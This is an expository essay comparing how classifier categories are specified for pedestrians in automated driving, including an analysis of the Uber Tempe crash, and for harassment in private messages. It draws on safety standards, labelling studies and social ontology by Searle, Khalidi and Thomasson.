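# Physical and Socially Defined Categories in Classifier Specification

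## The two sorts of class and the question between them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a message, to a class. Carmakers use classifiers to find pedestrians in camera images, and online platforms use them to find hate speech and harassment in text. In both cases someone first has to decide what the classifier should detect, and a statement of that decision is called its specification. The two cases seem very different to specify, because people cross roads whether or not anyone labels them, while harassment depends on norms about how people may treat one another. It is an open question whether specifying harassment is a different kind of problem from specifying pedestrians or a harder version of the same one.

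On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test car that Uber was running in automated mode hit and killed her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. The class then changed to "other" (an unknown object), alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and then went to "bicycle", to "other" and back to "bicycle". The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road the whole time. It did not predict a path fully in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

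A teenager might ask a former friend to stop writing and then get thirty more messages over a weekend, such as "hey" and "I know you're reading these". None of them contains an insult or a threat, and without the request to stop they might come from someone who is merely keen. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, faced this difficulty with Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. Many messages made sense only in light of earlier messages, sarcasm or a running quarrel, so the researchers showed their labellers the ten messages preceding each one. Earlier datasets often lacked this context. *Analyzing and learning the language for different types of harassment* (2018) relied on tweets labelled one at a time, and its conclusion acknowledges that a sequence of such tweets can amount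 to harassment.

### Labels, ground truth and specifications

Developers train a classifier of this sort on labelled examples. A label marks an example as belonging or not belonging to a class, and a labeller is a person who assigns labels. Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test the classifier. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, notes under "ground truth" that the labels need not match the real-world value.

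The harassment data show how ground truth comes about. Two people separately labelled each of 14,604 messages, and Lu and colleagues report that the two agreed on 97.2% of them. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because almost every message was harmless. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was only 0.112. The two figures imply that labellers who answered at random, each saying "harassment" as often as these two did, would have agreed about 96.8% of the time. A third labeller chose the final label for the roughly 400 messages on which the first two disagreed. Only 41 of the 7,528 messages that the adolescents had received ended up labelled as harassment, so a handful of those tie-breaks could noticeably change the class. Much of the dispute about harm categories (classes of content defined by a norm against them) depends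 on whether a labeller in this position is finding out which of the first two was right or deciding it.

A specification does a job that labels cannot. It is a statement of what counts as a correct output, and it covers inputs nobody has yet seen. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat a pedestrian classifier as a function from every possible camera image to an answer:

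*Pedestrian*: PixelArray → {yes, no}

A training set is a finite list of images with their answers. A specification constrains all pairs of image and answer, of which there may be infinitely many. A complete specification allows exactly one answer for each legal input. A partial specification determines the answer for some inputs and leaves the rest to examples. No one has yet written more than a partial specification for pedestrians.

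Safety engineers want a specification because their methods depend on having one. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics and software in cars, was written for ordinary programs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that it assumes behaviour is fully specified. Engineers start from a hazard, derive a safety requirement, refine that into a design, and check each stage against the one before. A training set cannot take the specification's place in this process, because it is necessarily incomplete, may not resemble what the car will meet, and often contains few dangerous situations, since these are rare. Training does not count as a check either, since a trained model fits its training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning method. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the loss by weighting each verification and testing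 method in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, become unusable, even when engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

The same reasoning applies to messages. Several thousand labelled conversations do not determine the right label for the next one or explain why it is right.

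### Five steps from concept to correction

Breaking the work into steps helps because the two sorts of class may differ at one step and not at another. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt part of this division from political science. They start from a background concept, meaning everything people understand by a term, and narrow it to a systematised concept, one explicit formulation chosen from those meanings before anyone builds a test. Labelling guidelines and classifiers come next, followed by the measurements they yield. This separation lets people argue about whether a definition is the right one without also arguing about whether a test captures it. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers similar steps, from safety requirements through datasets and testing to measures during operation. ISO already lists it as due for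 revision.

In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) work through the steps for a simplified emergency-braking project. Comparing that project with the harassment data gives the following sequence.

1. Choose the concept. The carmaker wants the car to avoid hitting anyone. The data team at its supplier needs pedestrians kept apart from riders in order to predict their paths, because a scooter moves faster than a walker and the car has to brake earlier. Lu and colleagues wanted to find aggression aimed at the adolescents, and they took over a published definition of online harassment as "interpersonal aggression or offensive behavior(s)" communicated electronically.

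2. Draw its boundary. In the braking project a pedestrian is any live person on foot, including one pushing a bicycle, so the woman in Tempe would have qualified. A person in a wheelchair counts as a rider, with an extra mark because wheelchairs are slower. Labellers ignore a reflection in a shop window, since the car might otherwise brake for nothing. Each rule carries its reason and a link back to the agreement it came from. The harassment guidelines asked whether a message was abusive, threatening, degrading, hostile or otherwise harmful towards a person or group.

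3. Label examples. Labellers on the braking project flag any frame they find ambiguous, and reviewers audit a tenth of the work every week. The seven people who labelled the Instagram messages had instructions not to read too much into slang, emojis or ordinary disagreement.

4. Test the classifier. Developers run it on examples that they kept out of training and compare its answers with the ground truth. For abstract concepts, Wallach and colleagues warn, there are no directly observable and universally agreed labels to compare with.

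5. Correct mistakes found in use. This may mean new data or new rules, and the braking project numbers each version of its rules so that every batch of labels can be traced to one. It may also leave the class alone. After the Tempe crash Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the class changes, which would help whether or not the class was right.

In practice the steps run in a loop. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on or research perception systems for automated driving, and found that teams frequently rewrite their labelling rules after labelling exposes a gap. One example was uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, which is a question about the boundary of the class.

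### The contrast at its strongest

If every labeller who looked at the Tempe recordings had marked the woman as a bicycle, they would all have been wrong. Without traffic law, social convention or even the word "pedestrian", a person would still be walking across a road and a car could still kill her. Whoever specifies this class is trying to describe something, and the description can be wrong about the facts.

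If no norm counted against writing to someone who has asked you to stop, the thirty messages would still have the same words and times, and the recipient would still dread the phone lighting up. But the sender would have done nothing that could be called harassment. On this view, the verdict of the labellers, or of the community they speak for, makes the messages harassment or not, so labellers who all pass them as harmless have not overlooked something that was already there. Whoever specifies harassment is then laying down a rule, and there is no further fact for the rule to match. If that is so, the engineering methods above lose their basis, because they all assume that a correct answer exists before anyone labels.

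This argument is powerful, but it conflates three questions: whether the instance exists, whether it belongs to the class, and who can be wrong about either.

The two cases are alike with respect to existence. The messages and their timestamps would be on the server even in a society with no norms. Existence can even be harder to establish on the road. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) shows street images in which a figure is so blurred or distant that nobody could tell from the picture whether it is a person. If we treat the harassment as the instance, rather than the messages, then we must also treat the pedestrian as the instance, rather than the person, and whether a given person is a pedestrian depends on where someone has drawn the boundary.

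Salay and Czarnecki contrast a requirement to detect all obstacles within ten metres with one to detect all pedestrians within ten metres. They think engineers could specify the first precisely in terms of what the sensors return. The second is hard to specify this way because nobody has a complete list of conditions for being a pedestrian. Schwirten and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about what is in the image from uncertainty about the class definition. For example, someone sitting on a bicycle at a red light is plainly visible but still hard to classify. Under many labelling guides, a person with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, which settles the case unless a parked car hides the foot. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules will cover every case.

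So convention plays a part in both classes. The physical facts don't require anyone to adopt the foot rule or to count wheelchair users as riders. The classes still differ, but more narrowly than the contrast first suggested. The foot rule sorts people by features that would exist without any norms, such as feet and wheels, whereas a norm is part of what "harassment" means.

The contrast treats error too simply, because labellers can be wrong about messages too. Suppose the teenager's request to stop came eleven messages back. Two labellers who see only the previous ten could agree that the latest message is harmless, and both would be mistaken under any rule that counts the request. Lu and colleagues gave their classifier the previous 50 messages, so in such a case it could be right and the ground truth wrong. Whether the recipient wanted the messages is mind-dependent, because it depends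 on what some people think, want or accept. It is also labeller-independent, because something other than the labellers' verdicts settles it. The strong form of the contrast wrongly assumes that whatever is mind-dependent must be settled by the labellers' verdicts.

It is less clear who can be wrong about the rule itself. If grouping wheelchair users with riders leads the car to expect the wrong speed, the braking tests will show that the grouping was a bad choice. For harassment, the labellers, the platform's policy staff and perhaps a whole community might be mistaken, though philosophers disagree about whether a whole community can be.

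### What would make the difference one of kind

Specifying harassment may well take more work at each of the five steps, but that alone would be a difference of degree. The problems differ in kind if one specification needs a step that the other does not, and if that step could not be done with more data, better labellers or more precise wording.

Most of the problems described so far fail this test. A few more frames of video may resolve the blurred figure, and a longer message history would have shown the missed request. Careful labellers make fewer mistakes than tired ones. One more line in the guidelines settles the case of the construction worker, though other odd cases will come up. A kappa of 0.112 also fails the test, since rare positives and missing context can both lower agreement, and neither is specific to harm categories.

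A more promising candidate for the difference is the choice of whose norms apply. Teammates may trade insults that they all enjoy but that their school would punish. A labeller cannot learn from more of their messages whether to use the team's standard or the school's, and finer wording can only record that choice after someone has made it. But someone on the braking project also had to decide that the car should distinguish walkers from riders, and more street images could not have settled that. The choice of norms therefore separates the two sorts of class only if it involves more than choosing what a classifier is for.

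## How the pedestrian class is specified

The purpose of a pedestrian classifier largely determines who counts as a pedestrian. This becomes clear when engineers define the class, because they end up both describing the people on a street and deciding which of them to count, often in the same rule.

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked at the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, raised the difficulty in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. As Salay and Czarnecki retell the argument, a self-driving car must recognise what is around it, and it may be impossible to specify that ability as completely as ISO 26262 assumes. Salay and colleagues had written more bluntly in 2017 that such abilities may be "inherently unspecifiable".

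The reason they give is that *pedestrian* is a human category. A car operates among people and has to sort things as people do, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, so examples are needed as well. "Human" here describes who uses the category. *Dog* and *tree* are human categories in the same sense and are about as hard to define by rule, so a category can be hard to define without depending on norms.

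Salay and Czarnecki propose adapting the standard to require the strongest partial specification developers can write, instead of a complete one, along with data requirements that cover what it leaves out. Developers could then use the partial specification to screen labels, generate new examples and monitor the classifier on the road.

### What two simple rules settle

Let *F* be the classifier and *I* an image. A condition *S* is sufficient for the class if every image that meets it gets the answer yes:

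*S*(*I*) ⇒ *F*(*I*) = yes

A condition *N* is necessary for the class if every image that gets the answer yes meets it:

*F*(*I*) = yes ⇒ *N*(*I*)

Engineers mostly use a necessary condition to reject images, since any image that fails it must be classified as negative. Meeting the condition doesn't establish that an image belongs to the class, and a sufficient condition can't be used to exclude an image that fails it. A single condition that was both necessary and sufficient would completely specify the class.

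Salay and Czarnecki give one sufficient condition and one necessary condition for being a pedestrian. An object is a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected. An object can be a pedestrian only if it is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. They present both conditions as highly likely to hold, not certain, and exceptions are easy to find.

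A rule that identifies pedestrians by their body parts and upright posture would include both a shop mannequin and a person riding an electric scooter. Including the mannequin is a mistake however the class is defined, because it is not a person, but including the rider is a mistake only if the specification separates riders from walkers.

Salay and colleagues had earlier set the height limit at 9 feet. This includes Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, but can exclude a street performer on stilts. A higher limit would include the performer but rule out fewer other things.

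Together the two conditions sort everything a camera might pick up into four groups.

| Has the parts and is standing | Under 8 feet | Answer from the rules | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Pedestrian | An adult at the kerb; wrongly, a mannequin |
| No | No | Not a pedestrian | A bus, a lamp post |
| No | Yes | None | A wheelchair user, a crouching child, a dog, a bin |
| Yes | No | Both yes and no | A performer on stilts, a tall statue |

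Labelled examples have to cover the group for which the specification gives no answer. This large group includes many of the people a car most needs to detect, such as someone who has fallen over or a child half hidden by a parked van. Salay and Czarnecki mention people in wheelchairs, people with a missing arm and people whose heads are behind something.

The group with two answers is a defect because Salay and Czarnecki's definition requires a partial specification to leave at least one permitted answer for every legal input. For the performer on stilts, one condition requires yes and the other no, so no classifier could satisfy both. An engineer would have to write the height limit into the first condition or decide which condition takes precedence.

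Even the adult at the kerb is harder to specify than the table suggests. Salay and Czarnecki write the first condition in formal logic: the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and these are connected. To apply it, software must find a leg in a grid of pixels, and nobody has a complete definition of a leg either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest fitting a jointed wire-frame model of the body directly to the image, but developers have to train such a model partly from examples, which the rule was supposed to replace.

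Another sort of rule says nothing about what a pedestrian looks like and instead links one answer to another. If *g* is a change to the image that should make no difference, such as added snow or a shift of one pixel to the right, then

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

Engineers call a change to an image that should not alter the classifier's answer an invariant. Invariants are useful because they extend a label to other images, so a label for a street in sunshine also applies to the same street in snow. But they cannot supply the first label, since a program that answered yes to every image would satisfy all of them.

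Invariants can also conflict with other sensible rules. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a figure that counts as a pedestrian should still count after it moves to another place in the image, and that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, since the figure might be a mannequin. If someone edits an image to move a pedestrian from the kerb to a shop window, the figure still counts as a pedestrian under the first rule but not under the second. An engineer can add a rule to resolve this, but that rule will have exceptions too.

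In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe, for the machine-learning part of an emergency-braking system called SMIRK. They made this possible by tightly restricting the conditions in which SMIRK operates. It runs in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, who moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrians come from the simulator's catalogue of eight figures, including one child and one construction worker. The non-pedestrian objects are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

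The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so nobody had to label the images. Borg and colleagues could also add a rule that pedestrians do not fly. In a simulated world, a full list of pedestrians exists because somebody wrote it. Even with the class completely specified, the requirements allow SMIRK to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

### What the gap costs

Salay and Czarnecki's estimate that a missing specification costs about half of the methods in ISO 26262 comes from a simple score. They gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2, and then computed

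score = total weight of the methods that still work ÷ total weight of all the methods

For example, if three methods had weights of 2, 1 and 1, losing the first would leave a score of 2/4, or 0.5. An interpretable model without a specification scored 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, averaged over the standard's four risk levels.

They also scored the reverse case, where engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the model. The score for testing then recovers almost entirely, to 0.97, while the score for verification drops to 0.26. So a specification matters most for testing, which makes sense because a tester needs to know the right answer but not how the model reached it. The scores measure how much of a rulebook remains usable, not how many faults the lost methods would have caught, and a few good methods might catch most of those faults.

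Walking through the workings of an interpretable pedestrian classifier is one of the methods that still work without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a person can spot bad logic this way because all humans are experts at recognising pedestrians. The missing specification matters less because this shared knowledge is a good substitute for it. Assuming that people have the same expertise in recognising harassment would require an argument.

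### Detecting every obstacle instead

A developer may not need a pedestrian class. Salay and Czarnecki add a step to the standard in which developers first ask whether they can state the safety requirement completely. If they can, they should write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

The pedestrian requirement fails this check, but the requirement to detect all obstacles within ten metres passes, since radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and some signal processing can meet it. The obstacle requirement is also stronger. Every pedestrian in the car's way is an obstacle, so a car that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian in its way, whether or not people in wheelchairs or on scooters count as pedestrians.

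A stronger requirement, that the car avoid other objects as well as pedestrians, removes the need to define "pedestrian" without making pedestrians less safe. The drawback is that the car also reacts to bins, bollards and perhaps plastic bags. Salay and Czarnecki think the stronger requirement is enough if the aim is only to avoid hitting pedestrians. It is less clear whether a platform could avoid defining harassment in a similar way.

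They give one case in which it is not enough. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs some way to tell which is a pedestrian. Such cases are presumably rare, but another of their examples comes up on every drive. A planner should allow for pedestrians moving unpredictably, because people have intentions, and should leave more room for them than for objects whose motion follows only simple physics. The software therefore has to tell the two apart.

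Salay and Czarnecki suggest a fallback for cases where the trained classifier reports a pedestrian with low confidence. A hand-written rule takes over and treats anything less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This necessary condition is useful here because it errs on the side of caution, although it seemed the weaker of the two rules. They concede that applying it to every object would be unrealistic.

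Obstacle detection also cannot meet the requirement that Borg and colleagues set for SMIRK, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can make the car brake for pedestrians, but it would make the car brake for other obstacles too. Borg and colleagues rated the danger of missing a pedestrian as very severe, but noted that the driver could still brake. They rated braking for no good reason as slightly less severe but much harder to control, since a driver can do nothing to counteract it. Their definition of braking for no good reason includes braking for a real animal or traffic cone in the car's way that the classifier has mistaken for a pedestrian. They expect the car to have other systems for large animals and for collisions in general.

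Avoiding the concept of a pedestrian works as long as false alarms do little harm. Once false alarms are also dangerous, someone has to specify which obstacles are worth braking for, which again means deciding where to draw the boundary.

### Purposes draw the boundary

Organisations specify the pedestrian class differently, and their treatment of wheelchairs shows this best. *nuScenes* is a collection of recorded street scenes that researchers use to train and compare detectors. For its detection task, *nuScenes* reduced its original 23 object classes to ten by merging similar classes and removing any with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became pedestrians, although a police officer is defined by an institutional role as well as a physical form. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices were assigned to "void", which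 means no class.

That threshold excluded wheelchair users because there were too few examples of them, not because anyone had judged that they aren't pedestrians. A class with few examples is hard to learn and hard to score, which is a good reason to leave it out of a benchmark. But the number of examples depends on whom the cameras happened to pass. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets, one of them a companion to nuScenes, and found wheelchair users extremely underrepresented. A carmaker that copied the benchmark's classes unchanged would leave out wheelchair users because few appeared in the images, which is a poor reason for a system that will be used on roads.

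ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* is part of OpenSCENARIO, a format engineers use to describe traffic scenes for simulators. Version 1.3 allowed three categories of pedestrian: animal, pedestrian and wheelchair. The release candidate for version 1.4 deprecates the wheelchair category, and engineers should now declare a wheelchair as a vehicle of the category "wheelchair". Animals are still classed as pedestrians.

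ASAM describes the list as part of harmonising the categories across its standards. It is probably better read as a list of things a simulator has to move, some of which step and some of which roll, than as an account of who goes on foot. Peng and colleagues also took wheelchair users out of the pedestrian class in their emergency-braking project, but they did so to get wheelchair users' speed right.

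Police in Massachusetts use yet another definition, from the Mass Crash Report Manual. It defines a pedestrian as anyone who is neither an occupant of a motor vehicle in transport nor a cyclist. The class includes people sitting or lying in the road, people on a "personal conveyance" and even people inside buildings. A car's sensors can't detect a person behind a wall, but carmakers don't need them to, so this last group doesn't undermine the argument for obstacle detection.

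The manual has an unusual rule for people thrown from vehicles. If a crash throws a driver out of her car, she remains an occupant for the purposes of that crash. If she comes to rest in the road and another vehicle hits her in a later, separate event, she is a pedestrian in that event. A photograph of her lying in the road could not show which she is, because her classification depends on what happened before and what happens next. The manual's stated reason is that officials want to evaluate countermeasures designed for specific groups of people. For instance, her ejection is relevant to evaluating seat belts, and the second collision is relevant to evaluating ways to warn approaching traffic.

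A car coming towards her should stop regardless of this distinction. SMIRK, however, would not be expected to stop for her, because Borg and colleagues limited its pedestrians to upright poses. Each definition is reasonable for its own purpose but would be wrong, perhaps fatally, for one of the others.

People do not always apply a written definition. An audit of 36 Massachusetts crash reports found the field for pedestrians acceptable in 27. Officers had left it empty in seven.

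International standards leave these decisions to developers. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because they perceive their surroundings badly. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, describe a loop in which developers test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, search for ones they don't know about, and modify the system until the remaining risk is small enough. This suits a class that nobody can completely specify, because it allows for hard cases that developers have not yet found. But each organisation still has to work out how to gather the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Developers likewise have to supply the class themselves before they can follow the steps in ISO's 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

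Instructions to labellers can be inconsistent and incomplete. *Mixed Signals*, a 2025 dataset of laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, was published with its labelling guide. It defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot and puts electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways in a separate class. The published definitions class mopeds as motorcycles and electric bikes as bicycles, but the instructions to labellers group mopeds with Segways and electric bikes with motorcycles. For unclear objects, the instructions include both "do not label" and a direction to use an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. They also include a table for edge cases, but it is almost blank.

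These problems have nothing to do with social norms, since mopeds are physical objects, and they arose even though the team had invested in quality control. Sloppy or conflicting guidelines for harassment are therefore weak evidence that harassment is a special kind of class.

People who agree on what counts as a pedestrian may still need to agree on how to define a pedestrian's position. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) discuss a requirement that a car locate every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres of their true position. Because a body takes up space, "true position" has no meaning until someone chooses which point on the body to use. They give the example of recording the part of the person closest to the roadway.

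Someone walking towards the road with a step of 80 centimetres has a leading foot about 40 centimetres ahead of the middle of their body, so two careful labellers, one marking the foot and the other the middle, would differ by most of the tolerance. The difference is larger with strollers, because labellers for *Mixed Signals* draw a single box around a parent and a stroller, and the point of that box closest to the road may well be the stroller's front wheel.

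Hawkins and colleagues' rule of measuring to the nearest part of a person is a convention, and people could have adopted another. The choice is not arbitrary, because a passing car would hit that part first. Once the convention is in place, physical distances on the street determine whether a label is correct, and anyone with a tape measure could check how many centimetres it is off by.

### A failure that no labeller had to find

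The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out, moment by moment, how Uber's software classified the woman killed in the Tempe crash and where it predicted she would go. Her later positions, and then the collision, showed that she was crossing, so nobody needed to label the recordings to find out that the predictions were wrong.

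The label "vehicle" was wrong under every proposed definition. "Other" was not strictly false, but the software assumed that objects with this label would stay where they were, and she was moving. "Bicycle" is debatable because she was pushing one, and a labelling guide could put a person and the bicycle they are pushing into one box, as *Mixed Signals* does with strollers. Under such a guide, the label might have been right.

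The software's prediction was still wrong. After settling on "bicycle", it expected her to ride along the lane. The crash therefore tested how the software used the class, and did not directly test how the class was worded. A mistake in how the class is used can occur wherever its boundary is drawn.

The crash also shows a difficulty with detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians. The car's radar detected her early, at a distance of roughly 110 metres. Detection within ten metres would have been too late, because a car at 44 mph covers that distance in half a second, and at the hardest braking Uber's software allowed it would have needed at least 28 metres to stop. To brake in time, the software had to predict where she would be, and it based that prediction partly on the class it had assigned her. It treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly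 in the car's path.

Better software could apparently have fixed this without anyone redefining a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classed the woman correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency-braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In 17 of 20 variations on the woman's movements the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The two results agree, although both companies had an interest in them and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors.

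The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road, not the software's misclassification of the pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor management of safety risks also contributed. The crash is therefore good evidence that the software misclassified the pedestrian, but weaker evidence about how much that error mattered on its own.

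According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. But elsewhere in the same report, the NTSB writes that the software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, and could even predict a crossing from their observed speed, but did not start from the assumption that they meant to cross. On either account, a rule about where people should cross affected the software's predictions of where they would. Arizona's traffic law made her crossing a violation, but she would have been in front of the car with or without that law.

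## What it means for a category to depend on social norms

The woman who died in Tempe broke Arizona's traffic law when she crossed the road. The philosopher John Searle called facts like the crossing "brute" and facts like the violation "institutional", because only the violation needs a human institution to exist.

In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) says that institutional facts have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, crossing the road where and how she did (X) counts as a violation (Y) under Arizona law (C). Searle illustrates the idea with a village that builds a wall around itself. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, and the stones keep people out only because people accept them as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. That status carries duties and permissions,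 which Searle thinks are the purpose of institutions.

The formula can be applied repeatedly. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise counts as entering a contract. An online platform's rules can work the same way. Pressing certain keys counts as sending a message, sending thirty messages to someone who has asked you to stop counts as harassment, and harassment counts as a violation, which permits the platform's staff to suspend the account.

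Context matters at each level. Searle remarks that you could train a dog to bark when a man carries a ball over a line, but the dog would not be seeing a touchdown. The dog would presumably also bark during practice and after the whistle. Likewise, two people who are courting might happily exchange the same thirty messages.

### Depending on minds and being a matter of opinion

Searle's rough test for whether a fact depends on people is whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The pull of gravity between the earth and the moon could have, but money and harassment could not. This dependence on people does not necessarily make whether something is harassment a matter of opinion.

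That conclusion depends on confusing two meanings of "subjective" that Searle distinguishes in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Something is ontologically subjective if it exists only because of someone's mental states. A judgment is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on the attitudes of the people making or hearing it. Mount Everest doesn't depend on anyone's mind, but the judgment that it is more beautiful than Mount Whitney is epistemically subjective. A pain in the lower back exists only because somebody feels it, but whether that person has the pain is a matter of fact, and a doctor can be wrong to deny it.

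Something can depend on minds, as pain and money do, without being a matter of opinion. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat such bills as money. But someone who takes one for worthless paper is mistaken, and so is a cashier who agrees.

Money has facts of this kind, but other mind-dependent categories may not. Searle also gives the examples of a stone that is a paperweight and a moon that is beautiful tonight. Both descriptions apply only because of how people regard the object. Anyone can find out whether people use the stone as a paperweight, but the moon's beauty remains a matter of opinion. Harassment could resemble either example, and some parts of its definition could resemble the paperweight while others resemble the moon's beauty.

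Searle adds that the attitudes themselves do not depend on observers in this way. A teenager who dreads a message dreads it whether or not anybody else thinks she does.

### Whose attitudes, and towards what

A kind can be "mind-dependent" in several ways. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, distinguishes them by asking whether the kind exists only if people have thoughts about it, and whether each instance exists only if people think of it as an instance of that kind.

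| Examples | Must people have thoughts about the kind? | Must people think of each instance as one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

A recession depends on people with beliefs and wants who trade, hire and lose their jobs, but none of them needs the concept of a recession. Racism likewise depends on people who hold others in contempt as members of a different group, but the racists may deny this, and their victims may never have put the concept of racism into words.

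Money can exist only if somebody has the concept of money, since otherwise there would be no practice of using it. But a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor is still money, even if nobody ever thinks about that bill. Khalidi argues that war works in the same way. Two countries might drift from a border skirmish into a war that neither declared and nobody at the time considered a war. A historian could later classify it as a war from the troops deployed, the casualties and the length of the fighting.

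Permanent residence depends on a decision about each person. Officials might refuse an applicant because they wrongly believe that she has a criminal record. She meets the conditions, but she is usually not a permanent resident until they approve her application.

Searle and Khalidi disagree about some examples. Searle imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people are hurt than at the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle thinks it is still not a war, because something is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi replies that a bystander or a judge could correctly conclude that the party had become a brawl, even if every guest insisted it was a party. On Khalidi's view, friends who all describe a string of insults as banter could also be wrong, although their agreement would be good evidence that nobody minded.

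Khalidi explains that wars and parties have causes and effects that are partly independent of what people call them, whereas a rule specifies the properties of a permanent resident. If a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, they would all have that ability, but sociologists would have no reason to study the connection because the law would have created it.

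A category can also change from informal to formal. In ancient Athens, people informally recognised the status of metics, or resident foreigners, before the constitution of Cleisthenes formalised it in 508/7 BCE. Something similar may happen when a platform writes a rule against conduct that people already resented. The informal category remains, so "harassment" can then refer either to conduct that users resent or to conduct that the company's staff have ruled against.

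### What a community cannot get wrong

If people's attitudes create a category, it seems that those people could not be mistaken about it. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that this is right within narrow limits. For an institutional kind K, such as money, her principle is roughly

*x* is K ⇔ there is a set of conditions *C* such that (1) the community collectively accepts that whatever meets *C* is K, and (2) *x* meets *C*

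Suppose Americans collectively accept that bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing are money. Any bill the Bureau issues then meets the condition they accept, so it is money. Americans could not later discover that such bills had never been money during the time they accepted this condition, because their acceptance is what made bills that met it money. With natural kinds, people can collectively accept something false, as they did when they accepted that whales are fish.

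A community is protected from error about the conditions it sets for a category, but its members can still all be wrong about whether a particular thing meets them. If every cashier in a town took a forged bill for a real one, they would all be wrong, because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing didn't issue it.

Thomasson's principle also covers only sufficient conditions. Suppose a community accepts that anyone who keeps writing after a request to stop is harassing, and also believes that harassment requires a threat. If harassment is an institutional kind, the thirty messages count as harassment because they meet the first condition, so the community is wrong about threats by its own rule. An engineer had to decide which of two conflicting conditions took precedence for the performer on stilts, but under Thomasson's principle the sufficient condition takes precedence.

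Outsiders have no protection from error. A visitor has to find out what counts as money, or as an insult, in someone else's society, and may get it wrong. Thomasson also excludes kinds such as recession and racism, which she calls opaque. They depend on people's beliefs, but not on beliefs about recession or racism, so a whole society can have them without knowing it.

Legal concepts are a harder case, because judges keep finding exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a signed agreement may not be a contract if someone signed under duress, and that no list of such exceptions is complete. Thomasson answers that a community can accept a condition that refers to a procedure, under which something is a contract if judges who followed certain rules and precedents *would* regard it as one. The category then depends on judgment, but an actual judgment can still be wrong,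 because a judge may fail to follow the rules.

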